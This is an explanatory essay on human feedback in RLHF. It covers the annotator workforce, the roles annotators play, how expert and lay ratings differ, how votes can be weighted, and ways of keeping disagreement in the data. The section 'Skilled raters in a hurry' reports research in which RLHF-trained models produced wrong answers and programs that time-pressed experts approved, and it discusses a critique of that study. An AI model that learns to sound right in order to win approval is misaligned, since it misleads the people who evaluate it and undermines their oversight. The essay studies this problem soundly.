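Anthropic limited the workers' freedom somewhat by telling them that lying isn't helpful and, in its longer instructions, warning them about invented facts and websites. The researchers still did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with broken links, which they could have checked by clicking. Choosing workers for their writing had not made them careful about facts.

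### The move to specialists

More recent reporting by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, excerpted by Almost Social (2026) in March, describes a different workforce. A Chinese version of the story, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* by 科技迷M (2026), explains why AI companies wanted specialists. Chatbots trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed checklists of standards for good work, which workers call rubrics.

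One worker in the story, Katya, is a former journalist who lost her job in content marketing to AI. She applied to Mercor, a company that supplies training data, and an AI interviewer called Melvin asked her about her CV. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions a user might ask, each with an ideal answer and a list of criteria that defined it. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results.

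The project ended within days. Mercor next offered Katya work grading real conversations with a chatbot, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. She had to judge, among other things, whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Her case is one example of a company recruiting people for one skill and then using them for another. An interview about a CV tests task expertise at best, and the company learns little from it about whether someone's answers and criteria will teach a model well.

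Other outlets describe the same market:

- Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places tens of thousands of experts, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, on part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.
- PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys that rate in October. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered copywriters $45 an hour or more.
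- Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who do this work on the side, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

Much about how laboratories use this labour remains secret. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. Outsiders also don't know what share of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people rather than other AI systems. In a typical purchase, Lambert writes, the laboratory and its supplier agree on long instructions, and the supplier delivers data in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The laboratory uses the first batches to refine its instructions and expects to discard more of them than of later ones. Lambert puts the price of a small contract at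 about $500,000.

The workers may know little more than the public does. Katya's managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client". She could apply the client's written criteria, but without knowing who it was, she could hardly guess what it would want in a case the criteria didn't cover.

### Three roles for an annotator

Whether that matters depends on what annotators are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

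- In the extension role, annotators judge answers as the system's designers would if they had time to judge them all.
- In the evidence role, annotators help the designers find something out, either about the world or about what a community believes or prefers.
- In the authority role, annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the wider public and the designers have agreed to accept their decision.

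Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they drink heavily and asks how much paracetamol they can take for a headache. Answer A gives the usual adult limit of 4 grams in 24 hours. Answer B gives no figure, warns that heavy drinking can make the usual limit unsafe, and tells the user to ask a pharmacist. Three annotators prefer A and two prefer B.

| Role | Question for the annotators | Whom to hire | What to do about the 3–2 split |
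|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer would the designers choose? | People who predict the designers' choices well | Ask the designers, who can overrule all five |
| Evidence about a fact | Is the usual limit safe for this user? | Pharmacists and doctors | Assume that someone is wrong and find out who |
| Evidence about opinion | Would most people find answer B evasive? | A representative sample of the public | Record the split, because it is the finding |
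| Authority | Should a chatbot ever give dose limits to people who may be at risk? | A random, representative group of the public | Settle it by a fair rule, such as a majority vote, and accept the result |

Specialists matter most when the question is factual. A majority vote can help with such questions only if each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. If five people judge independently and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. If most people don't know about the risk from alcohol and each of the five has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time, and adding more people like them lowers that figure.

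In the authority role, hiring only doctors would be a mistake, because a group of doctors doesn't represent the public. In the extension role, a pharmacist who ignored the company's policy would be a bad annotator even if the policy was medically unwise. But Coyne notes that if the designers want only the medically safest answer, pharmacists are the best people to extend the designers' judgment.

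Coyne classifies OpenAI's 2022 work as extension, because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. But they also wrote that the preferences of contractors and OpenAI's customers had shaped the model. Coyne classifies Anthropic's approach as evidence, because Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". But Coyne points out that Anthropic also discussed difficult cases with its workers on Slack, which made their judgments less independent.

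Coyne argues that mixing these roles can defeat the purpose of each. An annotator told only to check that answers are harmless doesn't know whether to apply the company's idea of harm, the community's or their own. Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree. Neither company tested the idea by giving different instructions to similar groups, and Ouyang and colleagues say the effect of instructions needs more study.

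Coyne proposes splitting the work. Pharmacists could check the dose, people familiar with the company's style could judge the tone, and a representative group could decide whether the chatbot should give such advice at all. Someone would still have to decide how much weight each judgment gets, a problem Coyne acknowledges but doesn't solve.

The distinction also affects who is responsible for mistakes. A company might say that doctors shaped its medical answers when the doctors mostly applied the company's own guidelines. Coyne warns that such claims can seem to shift responsibility to the annotators even though the company has kept most of the control.

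### What annotators are trying to do

Coyne's roles describe what a company needs from its annotators, but a learner also needs information about what the annotators were doing when they wrote or chose an answer.

**Writing an ideal answer** is close to showing, because annotators know that a model will learn from what they write. But OpenAI's contractors often worked from prompts that customers had written, so they couldn't choose examples to correct a particular misunderstanding. They had more freedom when OpenAI was training the first InstructGPT models and asked them to invent varied tasks and to write some instructions, each with several example questions and answers. That is more like a teacher choosing 2, 18 and 202 to illustrate even numbers.

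A model trained to imitate these answers is a literal learner, so it doesn't infer why a pharmacist added a warning about alcohol. The standard formula for reward models fits this data poorly because it needs a rejected answer as well as a preferred one, and the pharmacist wrote only one answer. OpenAI did use the written answers to adjust its reward model, shifting every score by the same amount so that these answers averaged zero. The shift doesn't change how any two answers compare.

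An annotator who ranks answers is usually just reporting which is better. The standard formula fits this task best because the annotator can see all the options. But the formula also treats each comparison as separate evidence, which is less realistic. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the company turned each ranking into 6 to 36 pairs. In a ranking of nine, misjudging one answer can affect eight pairs.

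The formula also can't distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. That could happen because everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake 27 per cent of the time, or because 27 per cent of people firmly prefer B. A company seeking evidence about opinion would want to average out the mistakes but keep the minority's opinion. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so its data seldom showed whether a choice was a mistake or a minority opinion.

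The two companies' rankings also contained different information. Anthropic's workers judged replies to their own messages, so they knew what they had wanted, while OpenAI's contractors often had to guess what a stranger had wanted. However, people may rate a reply too highly if it flatters them. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether one person should write the prompt and another judge the answers.

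In some of its instructions, Anthropic asked workers to consider what their choices would teach the model, as well as which answer they preferred. It told them not to "reward" the model for saying something false. If both answers had serious problems, workers were to choose a button near the middle of the scale to avoid teaching the model bad behaviour. Anthropic then left the weakest preferences out of its training data, so choosing the mildest option did keep the model from learning from that pair. It gave all the remaining choices equal weight, however strongly the worker felt.

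Anthropic asked workers to choose the worse of two replies when they were trying to provoke harmful ones. A learner without access to this instruction would infer that the workers liked threats and insults. Engineers have to reverse these choices before using them to make a model less harmful.

Late in the project, Anthropic also let its Upwork contractors edit an answer, and recorded the edited version as better than the original. An edit resembles the corrections that people gave to robots, but a reward model compares the two versions without a label showing which change mattered. Edits affected less than 10 per cent of the data from that stage.

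An annotator who follows a guideline passes on its writer's intent. OpenAI told its contractors to favour answers that admitted uncertainty, and InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the instruction was partly responsible. A learner that treated the contractors' choices as personal preferences would wrongly infer that they liked hedging.

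The standard formula can still work here if the scores represent what the guideline's author wanted and the noise represents mistakes in applying it. But a bad guideline acts like a shared misconception, which hiring more annotators won't correct. In the paracetamol example, annotators told to put helpfulness first might choose answer A even if they all knew about the risk from alcohol, and the reward model would then learn to prefer an answer that none of them thought was safe.

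**Writing a rubric** is closer to telling than showing. A pharmacist might give an answer 5 points for warning about alcohol and 3 for suggesting that the person ask a pharmacist, and take away 5 for stating the usual limit without qualification. Answer A would score −5 and answer B would score 8. Nobody has to compare the two answers, so the formula for noisy choice isn't needed, but the scores depend on the list being complete and the points being sensible.

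A pharmacist writing a rubric for answers about paracetamol may forget to include a step that has become automatic, such as asking what other medicines the user takes, since many cold remedies also contain the drug. A person reading the rubric might realise that the question still matters, but a model trained only to earn the rubric's points would get no reward for asking it.

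## Measurements of expert and non-expert feedback

A pharmacist who leaves a question out of a rubric might still catch a dangerous answer that a layperson would approve. Researchers can test this by having specialists and lay raters judge the same outputs. The two groups often disagree, but specialists also disagree with one another, sometimes about the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

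### Where specialists and lay raters diverge

Lay raters can miss factual errors. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that people who didn't know who wrote each medical answer rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. A reward model trained on ratings like these would learn little about accuracy.

Some problems in a response are harder to see than a wrong fact. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They distinguished comforting the writer from endorsing the writer's view of events. If someone posts that a friend ignored them at a party, "That must have hurt" is comfort, while "She clearly did it to humiliate you" endorses a guess about the friend's motive.

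Two raters with clinical training judged 60 of the replies and agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of lay raters caught only 18 of them. The lay raters also found the replies about equally helpful whether the model wrote as a friend (2.87 out of 4), as a therapist (2.78) or in no particular role (2.73), even though it endorsed people's views more when it wrote as a friend. Training on overall helpfulness would therefore do little to discourage endorsement. However, the clinical raters' agreement on endorsement was only 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the 30 instances leave out many that only one of them marked. Endorsement also isn't always a mistake, since a person may be right that their friend meant to be cruel.

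When experts and non-experts disagree about literary style, it is less clear that either group is wrong. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and chatbots to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. The table shows how likely each group was to choose the AI's passage. The percentages for prompted chatbots are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

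| Question and type of chatbot | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, prompted chatbot | 27% | 57% |
| Better writing, chatbot fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted chatbot | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned chatbot | 74% | 80% |

The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality (agreement was 0.08 on the same kind of scale, against 0.41 for the trained writers), but they favoured the prompted chatbots more clearly than random choices would have. The trained writers had also written the human passages. Nobody judged their own, but they may have shared tastes with the writers they judged. They later preferred the fine-tuned chatbot, which suggests that their earlier choices weren't simply loyalty to fellow writers.

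In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning shrank the gap between experts' and lay readers' majority votes on writing quality from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. A smaller gap remained in Chakrabarty and colleagues' larger set of individual judgments. Part of the gap may come from what readers look for. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) identified a mostly lay group of readers who prioritized readability and rich vocabulary. A company that wants to please the public would learn the wrong thing if it used feedback only from trained writers.

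Attentive non-specialists can sometimes match specialists at labelling texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how subject specialists, attentive non-specialists and crowd workers labelled the same texts. Where language models mostly agreed on the label, specialists agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time. Attentive non-specialists agreed about as often, and crowd workers much less often. Where the models disagreed, specialists agreed only 60 per cent of the time. For texts on which models mostly agree, a developer may therefore gain as much from hiring attentive non-specialists as from hiring specialists.

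### Skilled raters in a hurry

Skilled people can also approve wrong answers when they have little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to check each answer about a long story. They gave ten students with Python experience ten minutes to check each program, and the students could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF.

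RLHF made people approve the outputs more often but barely made the outputs more accurate. Readers' approval of wrong answers about stories rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. Programmers' approval of wrong programs rose from 30 to 48 per cent. After RLHF, readers more often approved wrong answers with complete confidence, while programmers more often chose 75 per cent confidence. The programmers usually relied on a few simple tests, which incorrect programs tended to pass after RLHF. These programs were also harder to read.

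Later work casts doubt on whether the training was typical. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the training examples lacked the information needed to identify the right answer. The reward model didn't receive the stories at all. Under those conditions, the model could learn to sound right without learning to answer correctly.

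Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three settings with the full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model, so the original result is still good evidence that a model can fool skilled people in a hurry, but weak evidence that normal RLHF teaches models to do so. It also doesn't show how much expertise would help, because Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability.

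### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Developers often treat an expert's judgment as the correct answer. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists and 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

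The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The ICC would be 1 if the psychiatrists all gave each response the same score and some responses scored higher than others, and 0 if the scores depended only on who was rating. The values ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response set out the limits of an AI's role) to 0.295 for active listening. Researchers commonly call values below 0.40 poor.

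The ICC can be low even when disagreements are small, because it also falls when the responses are of similar quality. Mean absolute deviation measures the size of the disagreements in points on the scale. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 have a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 have one of 0.67. The average deviation was 0.598 for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for those that might support self-harm and 0.461 for those that might punish behaviour related to ADHD. Jafari and colleagues conclude that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, though the average was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points.

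Interviews after the ratings suggested that the psychiatrists looked for different things. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI usually can't observe.

These approaches could lead to very different ratings, as the scores for boundaries show. Expert C gave high marks only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and scored 332 of the 360 responses as 2. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses that A scored as 4, C scored 163 as 2. Averaging the two scores would give each of those 163 responses a 3, which neither psychiatrist gave them.

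Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion could fix this, because one expert would have to abandon a defensible view. Their argument is convincing if the aim is to find out what psychiatrists think. But a company that only wants annotators to apply its own policy could state whether a reminder is required, and A and C might then give similar scores for boundaries. Someone would still have to choose the policy, and averaging the scores would hide that choice.

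The paper is also inconsistent about the harm scales. It describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later takes C's high harm scores, 4.73 and 4.78, to mean that C saw more danger than the others. If 5 does mean best, C saw the least danger, which would undermine the paper's claim that C was strict on every scale.

The study had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so it can't separate the approach from personal habit. Another safety-first psychiatrist might score responses quite differently from Expert A. All three trained in the United States. None rated the same response twice, so their individual consistency is unknown. Jafari and colleagues present the result as proof that such disagreement can happen, and call for more panels before anyone generalises from it.

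In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 ratings of conversations and mostly agreed with one another. The paper compares how closely raters match the experts with how closely the experts match one another, rather than treating the experts' ratings as the truth.

### Answers that may not express a preference

Both A and C could explain their scores, but some annotators may have no view to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people in surveys often answer questions they have no opinion about, or make up an opinion from whatever the wording brings to mind. They looked for signs of this in two datasets of prompts or responses that people had scored from 0 to 100.

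In the PRISM dataset, some people rated the same exchange more than once. One gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person probably had no preference in 25 cases and seemed to have formed a judgment on the spot in 14. Only one case seemed to show a real preference that had not yet settled.

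In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When two prompts meant the same thing, annotators' scores for them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases.

Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest did. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

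That figure doesn't show whether the filter removed random scores or real opinions. Random scoring could explain it, because someone who picks scores at random averages 50 and will look lenient beside people who give dangerous prompts 80. But a test based on gaps between scores also favours people with extreme views, because someone who rates nearly every prompt 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Someone who uses the middle of the scale can easily give two similar prompts scores 15 points apart, and removing that person would remove a more lenient opinion along with any carelessness. Some gaps may also be justified, since the researchers judged that four of their seven pairs of similar PluriHarms prompts differed in how harmful they were.

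Annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of their inconsistency. A filter based on consistency is therefore less likely to exclude one identifiable group, but it could still exclude people who share a lenient view of harm without sharing those traits.

Asking annotators the same questions again later would be a better test. If one annotator scores a prompt 40 both times and another scores it 90 both times, each has a stable view, and removing either annotator would lose that view. A developer could also keep all the annotators and drop only some of their answers, such as everyone's ratings of replies to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether any such filter would improve reward models.

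Filtering out the questions that divide people also has problems. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students on a graduate computing course judged 720 pairs of chatbot responses, once by scoring each response separately and once by choosing between the two. Only about a quarter of the pairs that strongly divided the students in one format did so in the other, so the division came more from the format than from the responses. Individual students expressed the same preference in both formats only 60 per cent of the time.

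Dropping the most divisive items, about a tenth of the data, raised agreement on individual scores from 0.48 to 0.70. Removing these items was bound to raise agreement, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels were more accurate.

### Weighing an expert against novices

If annotators differ in reliability and a question has a right answer, a developer can give some votes more weight. Suppose a pharmacist and six novices each say which of two medical answers is accurate. The pharmacist is right 90 per cent of the time and each novice 65 per cent. If their errors are independent and the two answers are equally likely to be the accurate one, the best weight for each vote is

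weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

This gives the pharmacist a weight of 2.20 and each novice 0.62, so the pharmacist counts for about three and a half novices. It takes at least five of the six novices to overrule the pharmacist.

Now suppose the novices share some misconceptions, such as believing that the usual dose of paracetamol is safe for heavy drinkers. These misconceptions lead all of them to give the same wrong answer on a quarter of the questions. On the rest, each novice is independently right 86.7 per cent of the time, so each is still right 65 per cent of the time overall. The pharmacist doesn't share the misconceptions and remains 90 per cent accurate on both kinds of question.

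| Who decides | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with a shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| One novice | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Majority of 17 novices | 90.1% | 75.0% |
| Pharmacist alone | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Pharmacist and six novices, one vote each | 85.9% | 74.5% |
| Pharmacist and six novices, weighted votes | 91.2% | 73.6% |

With independent errors, it takes 17 novices to match the pharmacist. The panel does worse than the pharmacist alone when everyone gets one vote, and slightly better when the votes are weighted. With the shared misconception, the panel does far worse than the pharmacist with or without weighting, and a majority vote of novices would never be more than 75 per cent accurate, however many were added. When all six novices contradict the pharmacist, the weights imply that the novices are right 82 per cent of the time, but the pharmacist is actually right 88 per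 cent of the time.

Developers seldom know these accuracies. Researchers have worked on combining labels from people of unknown expertise since at least 2009, and one approach is to infer people's reliability from how often they agree. This works when people's errors are independent, because the pharmacist agrees with any given novice 62 per cent of the time, while two novices agree only 54.5 per cent. When the novices share the misconception, the pharmacist still agrees with each of them 62 per cent of the time, but two novices agree 82.7 per cent of the time, so the pharmacist looks like the least reliable person on the panel, as did the one cook who knew not to rinse chicken.

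The remedy is to check some answers independently. Fifty questions with verified answers would usually be enough to tell someone who is 90 per cent accurate from someone who is 65 per cent accurate, provided that some of the questions are about things people have misconceptions about. Checking answers doesn't help with disagreements like the one between Experts A and C, because there is no verified answer about what an AI's role should be.

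### Asking the right person

The pharmacist may be an expert on doses but know nothing about tax. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) therefore let the rationality term β in the formula for noisy choice depend on the question as well as the person. They trained two simulated robots, one balancing a pole on a cart and one walking, using comparisons from four simulated teachers with different specialities.

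| How the algorithm chose teachers and questions | Reward, balancing | Reward, walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | 396 | 259 |
| Most expert teacher for each question | 756 | 890 |
| Most expert teacher, and similar options to compare | 580 | 950 |
| Most expert teacher, and a mix of similar and informative options | 794 | 939 |

The first two rows use the same method to select questions, so the difference between them comes from the choice of teacher. The last two rows deal with questions that cross specialities. Nobody is well qualified to judge whether an answer about doses is better than one about tax, so comparing answers on the same subject can help. But the robot may learn little from comparisons between very similar options, which could explain the drop in balancing.

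These are averages of only five runs, and the balancing results varied widely between them. More importantly, the researchers told the algorithm how expert each teacher was on each question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this isn't possible with real people, and say that they found it difficult to infer expertise in their early attempts.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) also assumes that the learner knows each teacher's error rate in advance. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) adds the cost of asking, so its algorithm chooses when to ask as well as whom. The algorithm did better than simpler strategies in the paper's tests. In practice, a developer who can pay for one specialist or many novices may do best to save the specialist for questions that novices are likely to get wrong in the same way.

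### Keeping disagreement in the data

Weighting and routing are both meant to produce one answer per question, even when people want different things. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites work by Davani and colleagues showing that majority votes can erase important differences between annotators. It extends this argument to experts.

Jafari and colleagues propose asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, then storing that approach with each score as a kind of source label. In the boundaries example, a developer would see a 4 from someone who accepts an implied disclaimer and a 2 from someone who wants an explicit one. A crisis hotline could train its system mainly on ratings from clinicians whose approach suits its work. Jafari and colleagues also suggest measuring agreement separately for each quality, averaging scores only where agreement is adequate, and treating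 strong disagreement as a reason for caution or human review.

Jafari and colleagues didn't train a model on such data, so their study supports their account of the problem better than their proposed solution. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite some evidence that the idea can work: in a study by Poddar and colleagues, reward models that learned to distinguish users with different preferences outperformed existing methods by 10 to 25 per cent. A general chatbot would still have to decide which preferences to follow when it knows little about the user.

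### Training annotators to fit the reward model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people choose the way a preference model assumes, instead of taking the usual approach of building a better model of how people choose. They used a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People compared short clips of the vehicle's route.

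People can reasonably compare the clips in at least two ways. They can add up the points earned within each clip, which the researchers call partial return, or they can use regret, which measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A clip in which the vehicle collects a coin by driving away from its destination can score better than another clip on partial return but worse on regret. A reward model built for one method will misinterpret the choices of a person who uses the other.

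In the first experiment, the researchers showed people the points or the regret for each clip. This made their choices fit the corresponding formula better, but it requires knowing the reward function that RLHF is supposed to discover. In the second, they taught one group to work out the points themselves and another to work out the regret, with ten people in each group. Both groups' choices fitted the intended formula better than a control group's.

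A better fit between people's choices and the algorithm's assumption didn't always produce a better reward function. When the algorithm assumed people used regret, choices by people trained to use it led to near-perfect driving more often than the control group's choices did. But when the algorithm assumed people added up points, choices by people trained to do that led to comparatively poor driving. Annotators can follow an assumption faithfully without giving the algorithm the information it needs.

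The training also transferred only partly to a different game. People trained to add up points still did so more than the control group, but those trained on regret did not use regret more. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to work out and this group reported more trouble concentrating. Changing only the wording of the question took less effort from people, but had a significant effect for only some formulas and settings.

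The games were small, and the researchers had taught everyone how they were scored. In most chatbot training, annotators compare single answers, for which the two formulas are largely the same. The method may matter more for agents that carry out long tasks, where an annotator might judge either the agent's decisions or the outcome.

Annotators may also change their answers without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their responses would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. They were showing rather than doing, but the standard reward model would treat their choices as ordinary preferences.
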